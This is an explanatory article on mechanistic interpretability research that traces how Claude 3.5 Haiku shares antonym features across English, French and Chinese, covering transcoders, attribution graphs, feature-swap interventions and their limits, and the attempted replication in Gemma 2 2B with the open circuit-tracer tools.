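# Shared "opposite" features across languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2

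## The question and the method used to answer it

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a lightweight language model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that the model uses largely the same internal components to find the opposite of "small" when it completes a sentence in English, French or Chinese. Other components, each specific to one language, detect the language of the sentence and produce the answer in that language.

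The finding bears on how a single model handles dozens of languages. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, describes two possibilities. There might be a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude" running in parallel, each with its own machinery, or there might be one shared core with translation at the input and output. A model with separate machinery would have to learn what an opposite is once per language, while one with a shared core could use in Chinese something it learned from English text. A model could also share some steps and duplicate others. Either design would produce the right French word, so researchers have to look at the steps between the prompt and the answer.

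### Three prompts with one meaning

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the same unfinished sentence in three languages. Each version stops just after an opening quotation mark, so the model's next output is the answer.

| Language | Haiku's answer | Unfinished sentence |
|---|---|---|
| English | big | The opposite of "small" is " |
| French | grand | Le contraire de "petit" est " |
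| Chinese | 大 | "小"的反义词是" |

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Apart from the quotation marks, these prompts share almost no tokens, and the Chinese one uses a different script from the others. A component that is active on "small", "petit" and "小" is therefore unlikely to be responding to spelling. The one-word answer also helps, because the whole computation happens before a single output and researchers can trace back from that output. The task has three parts, an operation (find the opposite), an operand ("small") and a language, and an experimenter can try to change any one of them while leaving the other two alone.

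### Tokens, layers and neurons

The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define the residual stream as this running sum. At layer i,

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

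where r(0) is the token's starting vector, a(i) is what the layer's attention part adds and m(i) is what its MLP part adds (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron). Later layers can thus draw on anything an earlier layer has added. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the likeliest next one.

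Attention layers move information from one token position to another, while MLP layers transform the information at a single position. In the antonym prompts, the model produces the answer at the last quotation mark, a token that has nothing to do with size, so attention layers have to bring the necessary information from "opposite" and "small" to that position.

An MLP layer consists of many simple units called neurons. Comparing the neurons that are active on the three prompts would not reliably show whether the languages share a concept, because neurons are typically polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. If the same neuron were active in English and in Chinese, the cause might be a shared concept of smallness or two unrelated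 concepts that both involve that neuron.

Some researchers still consider neurons a useful unit of analysis. On a test of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, Arora and colleagues found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. That is roughly as compact a set as the learned features that other researchers use instead of neurons. The earlier work on Haiku used learned features.

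### Transcoders

A transcoder is a second network that researchers train to imitate an MLP layer with parts that are easier to interpret. It takes in the same vector h as the MLP and tries to reproduce what the MLP puts out. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, their paper on the open-source library that made the same analysis possible in Google's Gemma 2 2B, write the computation in two steps:

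z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec z + b_dec

Each row of the matrix W_enc is a direction corresponding to one feature, and multiplying the row by h measures how strongly h points in that direction. The constants in b_enc shift these products, and the function f sets weak or negative values to zero. The result, z, is the list of feature activations, nearly all of which are zero. Each column of W_dec is the vector that one feature contributes to the output, scaled by that feature's activation, and b_dec is a constant.

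The list z holds many more features than the MLP's input h has dimensions, often 32 times as many or more. Training pushes the transcoder to reconstruct the MLP's output closely while keeping few features active at once. Keeping few active tends to produce features with one recognisable meaning, but does not guarantee it.

To work out what a feature represents, researchers find the passages in a large body of text where it is most active and check which output tokens it promotes. This takes judgment and can go wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, the paper that sets out Anthropic's method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report that they first thought a feature represented sums that end in 5, because they had looked at the text that came after the points where it was active. It actually represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They caught the error because they could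 run every two-digit sum through the model, but researchers can't check a feature labelled "smallness" this completely.

The equations above describe a per-layer transcoder, which imitates a single MLP layer. For Haiku, Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. This shortens the chains of features that researchers have to trace. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row with per-layer transcoders, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed the path into features at the first layer. However, a cross-layer transcoder can also hide real back-and-forth between layers.

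Anthropic's largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7 percent, so it does not capture a good part of what the MLP layers do.

### Attribution graphs

Replacing a model's MLP layers with transcoder features gives a replacement model. When it runs on its own, it drifts from the original because each layer's errors feed into the next. For a small 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

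To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a version that matches the original model's output on that prompt exactly. They add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce at each layer and position, as fixed quantities called error nodes, which nobody can interpret. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each other position) and the divisors the model uses to normalise its vectors at their values from the original run. Because the output matches by construction, the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

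The point of all the freezing is that everything between one feature and the next becomes linear. The strength of the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is a fixed weight. The weight adds up every direct route from the source's output vector to the target's input direction, whether straight along the residual stream or through attention. A target's total input is simply the sum of its incoming edges.

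Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "largeness" feature has an activation of 4 at the last position of the French prompt. Its output vector is (1, 2), and a later "say grand" feature has the input direction (0.3, 0.1). The weight is 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. If a French-detecting feature contributes 1.2 and an error node contributes −0.3, the total input is 2.9. With an activation threshold of 1, the "say grand" feature is active. Without the largeness feature, its input would be 0.9 and it would be inactive.

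Besides features and error nodes, an attribution graph contains nodes for the prompt's tokens and for the most likely outputs. It does not show why attention went where it did. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph for Haiku links the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", but omits the interesting part, the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to cover attention patterns. The original antonym graphs lack that extension, although one of their central steps appears to depend on attention.

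Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by estimating how much each node influences the output, directly and indirectly. They take the absolute value of each edge weight and rescale the weights so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. In the invented example, the three inputs of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3 become shares of 0.57, 0.34 and 0.09. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If the "say grand" feature supplied half of the input to the output "grand", the largeness feature's influence by that route would be 0.57 × 0.5, or about 0.29. Each node's score is the sum over all its paths to the output, and the default setting keeps the highest-scoring nodes that together account for about 80 percent of the influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

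Dozens or hundreds of nodes may still remain, many of them near-duplicates. Researchers group these by hand into supernodes, which are sets of features with related meanings and the same role in the graph. Grouping is hard to avoid because transcoders often split what a person would call one concept into many narrow features. When Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", they found no feature that was active on all twelve. They also tried clustering features automatically, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed. The features in a box labelled "antonym" are therefore ones that researchers chose to put together.

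### Interventions

A graph describes the replacement model, which could reach the same answer as Haiku by a different route, so Lindsey and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it on Haiku itself. They intervene by setting a supernode's features to new values while Haiku runs, then compare the result with the graph's prediction. They fixed their feature labels and groupings before measuring the effects, so the results could not influence those choices.

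The most informative interventions swap one concept for another. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph shows Texas features as an intermediate step. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features and inserted California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Damaging a model can also change its answer, but it would rarely produce the capital of the state whose features were inserted. They made the same kind of swap for the operation, operand and language of the antonym prompts, and in each case the answer changed as predicted.

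Cross-layer features complicate such experiments because an effect can be counted twice. If an experimenter added a feature's output at layer 2 and again at layer 3, the change at layer 2 might already have caused part of the change at layer 3. Anthropic avoids this with constrained patching. The researchers choose an intervention layer, calculate the MLP outputs up to that layer with the altered features, and hold them at those values. Only the layers after it respond freely.

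Some effects of suppressing a feature are better evidence for a graph than others. Suppose a graph has feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a word. Suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, because the experiment applies the same fixed weights the researchers used to draw the edge. If B lies before the intervention layer, this agreement with the graph is guaranteed. The real test is whether C falls and the word changes, because the original model's later layers have to carry the effect. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important check. Outputs are also easy to read and don't depend on how anyone labels a feature.

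However, to change an answer, the researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values or insert new ones at well above their usual strength, and they typically reported the intervention layer that gave the largest effect. A successful swap is good evidence that the features can steer the answer in the predicted direction, but weaker evidence about how much they contribute without intervention.

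Broader tests by Ameisen and colleagues support the same conclusion. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. But when they disturbed the 18-layer model and its replacement in the same way, the two agreed fairly well one layer later and then less in subsequent layers as the errors compounded. The graphs seem decent for identifying the main steps but poor for estimating the exact sizes of effects over long chains.

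The method also does not work on every prompt. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published examples, including the antonym prompts, as success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and add that even these capture a small fraction of what the model does. They offer the examples as proof that a mechanism exists in a given context, but the examples do not show how common it is. Collecting more cases was slow because, according to Anthropic in 2025, understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of a few dozen words.

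## The antonym circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The antonym circuit has two pathways that join near the end. One computes the meaning of the answer, "large", mostly with language-independent features. The other tracks the language of the sentence and selects a word in that language. Lindsey and colleagues describe the French version in the most detail.

### From "petit" to "grand"

The French prompt is `Le contraire de "petit" est "`. Haiku's tokenizer splits "contraire" into "contr" and "aire", and neither piece means "opposite" by itself. Early features recombine the pieces. In the graph, a group of French "opposite" features then leads to antonym features that also respond in other languages. The word "petit" is a single token and activates language-independent features for small size.

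The remaining computation happens at the last quotation mark, where a group of antonym features becomes active in the middle layers. In ordinary text, these features are active just before the opposite of a recent adjective, so they represent something like "an opposite comes next" rather than the word "opposite". Together with the size features from "petit", they activate features for largeness and for saying "large", which are also language-independent. A weaker "predict size" group also contributes, but Lindsey and colleagues left it out of their simplified diagrams.

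The language strand starts in the first few layers, also at the last quotation mark. Some of its features respond to an opening quotation mark in French text and others to the beginning of a French document. A quotation mark alone is weak evidence of the language, so these features must draw on the words before it. The full graph suggests that Haiku picks up cues from several of them. The French-detecting features activate "say large" features specific to French, which combine with the shared "say large" features to make "grand" the most likely next token.

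The English and Chinese graphs have broadly the same structure. Each has its own features for the word "opposite", the quotation mark and the final output. Between these, the two graphs share groups of features for smallness, antonyms and largeness.

### How many features the prompts share

Lindsey and colleagues call the middle groups multilingual because the text samples that most activate the groups' features come from many languages, and because 20 of the 27 features were active on all three prompts. However, only 10 of the 27 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

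About three quarters of the features, 20 in all, were active on all three prompts. A feature active only in English would have failed this test, even if it had a French or Chinese counterpart. Ten of the 20 also had enough influence to survive pruning in every language. The other 10 fell below the cut-off in at least one graph.

The difference may arise because Haiku actually relies on different shared features in different languages. A feature could also fall just above the cut-off in one graph and just below it in another, so that a small difference in influence makes it seem present in one and absent in the other. Transcoders also split concepts, so different graphs may contain different narrow features that do the same job. For this last reason, Lindsey and colleagues consider the amount of generalisation they find to be a lower bound.

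The 27 features come from groups that the researchers had already judged to be multilingual. The denominator excludes the language-specific groups, so neither figure is the proportion of the whole circuit that the languages share. The counts mostly show that the label "multilingual" is reasonable for these groups, though not for every feature in them on every prompt.

### Changing one part at a time

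A feature can be active in three languages without having the same effect in each, so Lindsey and colleagues tested this by replacing the operation, the operand and the language separately. The table gives the strengths of the suppressed (old) and inserted (new) features as multiples of their normal activation.

| Edit | Where in the model | Strength (old, new) | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
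|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym to synonym | Middle layers, last token | −5×, +6× | little | minuscule | Chinese for "tiny" |
| "Small" to "hot" | Early layers, token for "small" | −0.5×, +1.5× | cold | froid | Chinese for "cold" |
| One language to another | First few layers, last token | −5×, +6× | 大 (Chinese for "big") | big | grand |

To change the operation from antonym to synonym, the researchers took synonym features from an English prompt, "A synonym of 'small' is", and inserted them into all three antonym prompts. In French, Haiku then began the word "minuscule", French for "tiny". If French had its own machinery for antonyms and synonyms, the English-derived features should have done nothing or produced an English word. Across the three prompts, the "say large" groups fell to between 0 and 20 percent of their usual activation. The groups for "small", "opposite" and the quotation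 mark necessarily stayed at 100 percent because they come earlier in the computation than the edit.

Swapping the synonym and antonym features also did more than reverse a single direction, because the two sets are not opposite vectors. Their input directions all have positive inner products with each other, meaning that they respond to partly similar inputs, and their output vectors are at most slightly opposed. Subtracting one set is therefore not the same as adding the other. The two sets look like related, alternative operations in Haiku rather than two ends of one scale.

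To change the operand, the researchers replaced features at the token "small", "petit" or "小". Many features at this token seem to respond simply to the word itself. The researchers chose the features with the most influence on the answer, which represent the size aspect of "small", and swapped in heat-related features from an English prompt about "hot". Haiku then answered "cold" in the language of each prompt.

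This edit is probably the most informative of the three. The inserted features represent "hot", but Haiku output "cold", a word that was in neither the prompt nor the inserted features. The rest of the circuit must have applied the antonym operation to "hot". The activations also fit this account. The "say large" groups fell to 12 percent or less, while the antonym, "opposite" and quotation-mark groups stayed between 99 and 110 percent, even though the antonym features come after the edited ones and could have changed.

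Unlike the other edits, the language edit deliberately targets language-specific features. It tests whether Haiku can change the language of its answer while keeping the meaning. Lindsey and colleagues switched the language features from English to Chinese, Chinese to French, and French to English, and each time Haiku gave the word for "big" in the new language. The prompt itself stayed in its original language, so the altered features at the last position were enough to override it.

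An experimenter can change either the language or the meaning and keep the other, but changing the language can disturb the features that carry the meaning. In one of the three language swaps, the activation of the shared groups fell by about a quarter or more, although the answer still had the right meaning.

### Does the unnatural strength matter?

Ordinary text would rarely, if ever, activate a synonym feature in Haiku at six times its normal level. The model's behavior at that strength might reveal little about its usual computation, and Lindsey and colleagues themselves call the strength unnatural.

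The objection is partly valid, since a successful swap provides little evidence of how much the features contribute at their ordinary strength. The prompt also still contains the word "opposite", "contraire" or "反义词", and the researchers removed only part of the signal from that word, so the inserted features have to overcome the rest.

The activation strength needed to change Haiku's answer varied across swaps in the Dallas prompt. Features for California and Georgia worked at twice their normal activation, but those for British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire needed eight times theirs. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the latter group fits less naturally into a computation about US states. A high multiple may therefore mean that the inserted features fit the prompt poorly, rather than that they are mislabeled.

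I think the strength does much less damage to the claim that languages share the operation.

That claim rests on a comparison between languages. The synonym features began to dominate at about four times their normal activation in English, French and Chinese. If features from an English prompt had been partly specific to English, the French and Chinese prompts should have needed a higher multiple. The operand edit avoids most of the problem because it worked at 1.5 times normal activation.

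Research on function vectors gives another reason for caution. Researchers extract a function vector from a model's activations on examples of a task, then add it to the activations on another prompt to make the model perform that task. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that their antonym and synonym features can be understood as function vectors. But *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that function vectors are not independent of language. Vectors extracted from French prompts push models towards French answers, such as French antonyms. The effect is substantial in the larger models tested and negligible in the smaller ones.

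Vectors from Spanish prompts push towards French almost as strongly as vectors from French prompts do. French was the only alternative to English in that test, so the vectors may represent something closer to "not English" than to "French". The same paper examines "concept vectors", which are less sensitive to prompt format and have almost no such effect.

These results can be consistent with the findings in Haiku, because a function vector sums a lot of activity and could easily mix the operation with the language, while a transcoder is meant to separate them into different features. Still, Lindsey and colleagues took their synonym and "hot" features from English prompts. Repeating the edits with features from French or Chinese prompts would be a useful check, especially because Haiku treats English differently from the other languages.

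### English as the default output

The shared "say large" features often have stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages. To produce the French word "grand", Haiku relies more on an additional step through French-specific "say large" features.

French quotation-mark features promote French words, but in the English graph, the English quotation-mark features have only a weak and mixed direct effect on the English "say large" features. They seem to work mainly by double inhibition, suppressing other features that would suppress the English word. The strongest negative edge from one English quotation-mark feature goes to a feature that promotes "large" in Romance languages such as French and suppresses it in other languages, especially English.

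As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the shared features add 2 to the logit of "large" and 0.5 to that of "grand", while an active Romance-language feature adds 2 to "grand" and takes 1.5 from "large". With both active, "grand" wins by 2.5 to 0.5. If an English quotation mark switches the Romance-language feature off, "large" wins by 2 to 0.5. The quotation mark helps "large" only indirectly, by switching off the feature that suppressed it and promoted "grand".

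Double inhibition is hard to find with attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the graphs show only active features by default, so they omit any feature that another has fully suppressed. Researchers can add such a feature, but they first need to suspect that it matters, and a transcoder for Haiku has millions of inactive features on any prompt.

The language edits are also inconclusive. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced French-detecting features with English ones, Haiku answered "big". The English features may have caused this by double inhibition, but removing the French features might have been enough to produce the default answer. The shared features' stronger direct effects on English words are easier to interpret. They mean that these features favour English at the output, even though they respond to the same concept in all three languages.

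### How "small" becomes "large"

Anthropic wrote in its summary for general readers that the concepts of smallness and oppositeness "trigger a concept of largeness". The original graphs contain edges from "small" features to "large" features, but they don't show why smallness leads to its opposite in this prompt and not in others.

The difficulty comes from attention layers, which consist of many heads. Each head sets how much to draw on each earlier position, and it transforms the information it brings from there. The antonym features seem to change how much certain heads draw on each position. The graphs hold these weightings, called attention patterns, fixed, so they show no edge for this kind of influence. Lindsey and colleagues drew the connection as a dotted line and described the case as a kind of "counterexample" that demonstrates a weakness of their method.

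In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues returned to the same French prompt with a method for explaining attention patterns. A head calculates a score for each earlier position by comparing a query, from the position where it is working, with a key from the earlier position. If features describe the activity at both positions, the score splits into a sum over pairs:

score = Σ a(i) × a(j) × w(i, j) + terms for biases and errors

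Here a(i) is the activation of a query-side feature, a(j) is the activation of a key-side feature, and w(i, j) measures how well the head matches the two features. Suppose an "opposite" feature at the last quotation mark has activation 3, an "adjective" feature at "petit" has activation 2, and their weight is 0.5. The pair adds 3 to the score for "petit". Attention is proportional to the exponential of the score, so this would multiply the attention on "petit", relative to any other position, by about 20.

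Kamath and colleagues also measured how much each head contributes to an edge between two features. This is difficult with transcoders because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features. They instead used sparse autoencoders, which break down the residual stream into features at every layer, so each edge crosses only one layer. The drawback is that effects through the MLP layers are no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt studied.

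On the French prompt, they found that a limited set of heads carries the edges from "small" to "large". When they suppressed the "opposite" features on the query side, the probability of "grand" fell considerably, and Haiku began to predict "petit" and words of similar meaning, such as "peu" (little) and "faible" (weak). Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. These results support an account that Lindsey and colleagues could only propose, in which signals about opposites affect where these heads attend, and the heads help turn smallness into largeness.

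The result also makes the earlier operation edit harder to interpret. If weakening the "opposite" signal is enough to make Haiku more likely to output words close to "petit", some of that edit's shift towards synonyms may have come from suppressing the antonym features rather than inserting the synonym ones. The operand edit doesn't have this problem, since there is no particular reason why suppressing "small" alone would make Haiku output "cold".

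Fixed attention patterns may also help explain why the operation edit had to be so strong. In their own intervention experiments, Ameisen and colleagues kept attention patterns at their original values. If the antonym experiments did the same, the inserted features could not change where the attention heads attended and had to change the answer by other routes.

The words a head attends to don't explain how it turns one meaning into its opposite, but earlier work on smaller models shows that a single head can do something similar. *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* describes a test with 54 pairs of English opposites. For each head, the author passed every word through the matrix that the head applies to the words it attends to, then checked which of the 108 words scored highest in the result. In Pythia-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, the top word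 for the best head was the listed opposite a little over 60 percent of the time. Some of the errors were reasonable, such as "soft" for "loud" where the list had "quiet".

By visual inspection, 11 of the 13 models in that study had such heads. The matrices also tended to reverse the directions they scaled most strongly. This could explain how a head computes an opposite, but an attempt to isolate and manipulate those directions was inconclusive. Removing heads one at a time gave mixed support. In two of four models, removing the head that scored best on the word test did the most damage to antonym prediction.

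Haiku's heads may work in a similar way, but calling them "opposite heads" would be premature because they may have other functions. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied Haiku's attention heads on a broad range of text in *HeadVis* and found that a head's role in one narrow task rarely describes its overall behaviour. For example, a head that earlier work had linked to measuring line width also connected the parts of split words and the two tokens of a year. They also found induction heads that match words across antonyms or across languages. Induction heads find an earlier match for the current word and copy what came after it, so these heads use antonyms to find the match without necessarily turning a word into its opposite.

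## The search for the same circuit in Gemma 2 2B

Only Anthropic can repeat the experiments on Haiku, because it has published neither the model's weights nor the transcoder. Outsiders can browse the antonym graphs, but they can't change a feature and run the model again. On 29 May 2025, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open-source library that applies the same method to models anyone can download. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the library to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme who were mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. Decode Research connected the library to Neuronpedia, a website where users can create and explore attribution graphs without writing code.

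The developers had already used the tools to study multilingual representations and other behaviours in two small models: Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has about two billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B.

An open model matters here because the Haiku result depends on many choices by the researchers, such as which features to group and how strongly to change them. With Gemma, a sceptic can regroup the features, try another adjective or lower the strength. This costs little because Gemma 2 2B runs on Google Colab's free processors. Lin (2025) reports in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by mid-June 2025. One of those users called the technique "surprisingly accessible" in *Micro-experiment*, which is about how Gemma represents gender.

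### From a prompt to an intervention

The user first loads Gemma and a set of transcoders. The library began with per-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind had already trained and published. The set on Neuronpedia has about 16,000 features for each of Gemma's 26 layers, or roughly 426,000 in total, while Anthropic's transcoder for Haiku has 30 million. Larger transcoders tend to split concepts more finely, so Haiku's count of 20 shared features out of 27 would not be directly comparable with a count from Gemma.

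Next, Hanna and colleagues' library works backwards from the model's most likely next tokens. By default, it starts from the top ten, or fewer if those already cover 95 percent of the probability. For example, if "grand" had a probability of 0.90 and the next two candidates had 0.04 and 0.02, the graph would start from those three. One backward pass through the frozen model gives the direct effect of every earlier node on a chosen target. The library repeats this for the features themselves, so long prompts, which have more active features, take longer.

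Users can also trace the difference between two logits. On the French antonym prompt, tracing "grand" minus "big" would highlight what makes the model answer in French rather than English, since both words have the right meaning.

The library then prunes the nodes using the same rule and default threshold as for Haiku. It also keeps the edges that account for 98 percent of the influence, according to the documentation by Hanna and colleagues.

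Researchers must still group the remaining features by hand. Neuronpedia helps by showing a model-written label for each feature, but the label depends on the information the model is given. In Lin's example, an older labelling method described a layer-20 feature as "citation numbers". A newer method, which also used the tokens that came after the feature's strongest activations, labelled it "say 8" because those tokens were all "8". This distinction matters for antonyms because a feature that represents largeness and one that promotes the word "large" have different places in the circuit.

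In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tested such groupings on 15 Gemma graphs that the library's developers had annotated by hand. They gave a language model a group's description and ten feature descriptions, and asked it to pick the one feature that belonged to the group. It was right 67 percent of the time for human-made groups and 81 percent for groups that another language model had made from the 50 most influential features in each graph, compared with 10 percent by chance. The human groups are clearly better than arbitrary ones, but the test may favour machine-made groups because language models also wrote the descriptions and did the judging.

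The last step is the intervention, in which the user specifies a layer, a token position, a feature number and a new value. For example, the instruction (8, 3, 3829, 5.0) sets feature 3829 in layer 8 to 5.0 at position 3. The library returns the new logits and feature activations. Since August 2025, users have also been able to intervene on the Neuronpedia website, as Lin (2025) describes in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*.

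### The antonym graph

*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, August 2025) reviewed the first replications. Its authors came from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. The review includes a Gemma 2 2B graph for `Le contraire de "petit" est "`, the French prompt Anthropic had used with Haiku. The caption gives only the model and the prompt. The review does not describe the graph's feature groups or their layers, and it reports no intervention on them.

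Hanna and colleagues write in their library's documentation that its main tutorial, `circuit_tracing_tutorial.ipynb`, replicates two findings from the Haiku study in Gemma, but they don't name the findings there. In their paper, they work through two cases, the capital of the state containing Dallas and a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan. Neither the paper nor the review describes repeating in Gemma any of the three antonym edits made in Haiku, to the operation, the operand or the language.

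Gemma seems to have some of the parts such a circuit would need. Neuronpedia lists a feature in layer 10 that most strongly promotes "contrary" and "opposite", and also promotes the French "contraire", the German "Gegenteil", and the Spanish and Italian "contrario". However, this feature comes from a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream, so it would not appear in a transcoder graph. The promoted words also don't show that the feature is active on text in all these languages, because if Gemma's output vectors for the translations are similar, a feature that promotes one of them will also promote the others. Even a feature that does recur across languages may not have the function its label suggests. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) addresses this problem for translation features in Gemma.

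Neuronpedia has transcoder features with the machine-written labels "French language" in layer 24 and "French text" in layer 25. These could plausibly belong to the part of the circuit that selects a French word, but no evidence links them to this prompt.

A small model could also produce "grand" more simply. "Petit" and "grand" are a very common pair in French, and Gemma might have learned the pair directly, without using a concept of largeness shared with English. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report a similar shortcut on the Dallas prompt, where Gemma activates features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin", but the graph also contains direct paths from Dallas to Austin.

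Repeating Haiku's operand edit, in which inserting "hot" features led to "froid", would help separate the two possibilities, because a memorised link between "petit" and "grand" could not produce "froid".

The tools can make this kind of edit. In the Dallas case, Hanna and colleagues set Gemma's Texas features to −4 times their normal activation and inserted California features at 10 times their normal activation. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features and constrained the intervention to layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 to 9 percent, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30 percent. This is good evidence that Gemma can use an intermediate concept to find an answer, although the intervention strengths are again far outside the normal range.

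### A Spanish sentence about basketball

The best-documented language experiment in Gemma uses the prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", which means "Fact: Michael Jordan plays". Gemma normally continues with "baloncesto", Spanish for basketball. The task involves no antonym, but like the antonym task, it separates a meaning (basketball) from the language the model must express it in.

Hanna and colleagues used the Gemma Scope per-layer transcoders and found separate groups of features for basketball and for Spanish. The link to their annotated graph lists every feature they grouped, with its layer and position. The basketball features are at the token "Jordan" in layers 1, 4 and 7, and at the last token in layers 18 and 21. The language group, labelled "Spanish / non-English text", has 13 features, all at the last token between layers 17 and 25. In Haiku, some language features were already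 active in the first few layers, but this difference could reflect which features the annotators chose to group.

To test the language group, Hanna and colleagues set its features to −2 times their original values at every position except the special marker that starts the text. They kept the features suppressed while Gemma generated several more words. This changed the continuation from the Spanish "baloncesto en la NBA" to the English "basket for the Boston Celtics". The text was still about basketball, although Jordan never played for the Celtics.

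Haiku's language edit included inserting features of another language. Hanna and colleagues didn't do this, and Gemma still switched to English. This makes it more plausible that English is Gemma's default output, as it appears to be Haiku's, and that other languages need an additional signal. But a value of −2 subtracts twice a feature's usual contribution, which may push the model away from Spanish rather than just removing the signal for it. Setting the features to zero would be a cleaner test of the default.

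The label "Spanish / non-English text" leaves open whether all 13 features are specific to Spanish. If some respond to any language other than English, suppressing them would produce English without showing that Gemma has a component specific to Spanish. Replacing them with French features and getting a French continuation would be stronger evidence.

Hanna and colleagues also don't report how many of the basketball features are active on the same sentence in English. The case therefore shows that meaning and language are separable in one Spanish prompt, but it doesn't measure how much Spanish and English share. The comparison should be easy to make, since a code example in their paper already traces an English version, "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

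| Study | Transcoder | Prompts | Reported edits | Who can rerun it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, antonyms | Cross-layer | English, French, Chinese | Operation, operand and language swapped | Anthropic |
| Gemma 2 2B, antonyms | Both types available | French graph in the August 2025 review | None in the library's paper or the review | Anyone |
| Gemma 2 2B, Michael Jordan | Per-layer | Spanish | Spanish features set to −2×, continuation in English | Anyone |

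### Limits that the replicating groups found

In their August 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues write that the replications reproduced many of the original findings and generally gave sensible graphs, though some pieces were missing or impossible to interpret. EleutherAI wrote its own library, and Goodfire built an internal version that it used on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. These separate implementations give the method broader support than the Gemma language case has, since Ameisen and Lindsey helped write both circuit-tracer and the original Haiku papers.

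Each graph is limited to a single prompt. The reviewers compare a graph to an "execution trace": it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Similarly, a graph for "petit" can't establish that Gemma has a general procedure for finding opposites. The model might handle "chaud" (hot) or "rapide" (fast) differently, and even the reverse question, the opposite of "grand", would need its own graph.

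Automatic grouping makes it more practical to examine many prompts. Patel and colleagues ran their method on 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries, at a cost of about five cents per graph. In 97 of them, it found a group for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing that group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activation raised it. A similar run on antonyms in several languages would provide much more evidence about Gemma than one French graph. But the automatic labels would need checking, because the method ignores each feature's layer and position, and its groups were too coarse to show the known structure on arithmetic prompts.

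Error nodes are another limit. The reviewers report that in many cases there are so many of them that they hide the important circuits. They measure this with a replacement score, the fraction of the influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. One type of per-layer transcoder for GPT-2 scored 0.72, so more than a quarter of the influence came from parts of the computation that the transcoders had failed to reproduce. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better in their tests, but not dramatically. The review gives no score for the French antonym graph. If an error node carried the step from smallness to largeness, the graph could contain the right features for both and still not show how Gemma connects them.

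Transcoders can also break up structures that the model represents as a whole. Other researchers have found evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs for addition show many separate features that work like entries in a lookup table. Similarly, if Gemma represents size along a continuous scale, a transcoder might divide it into "small" and "large" features, making finding an opposite look like a jump between two concepts.

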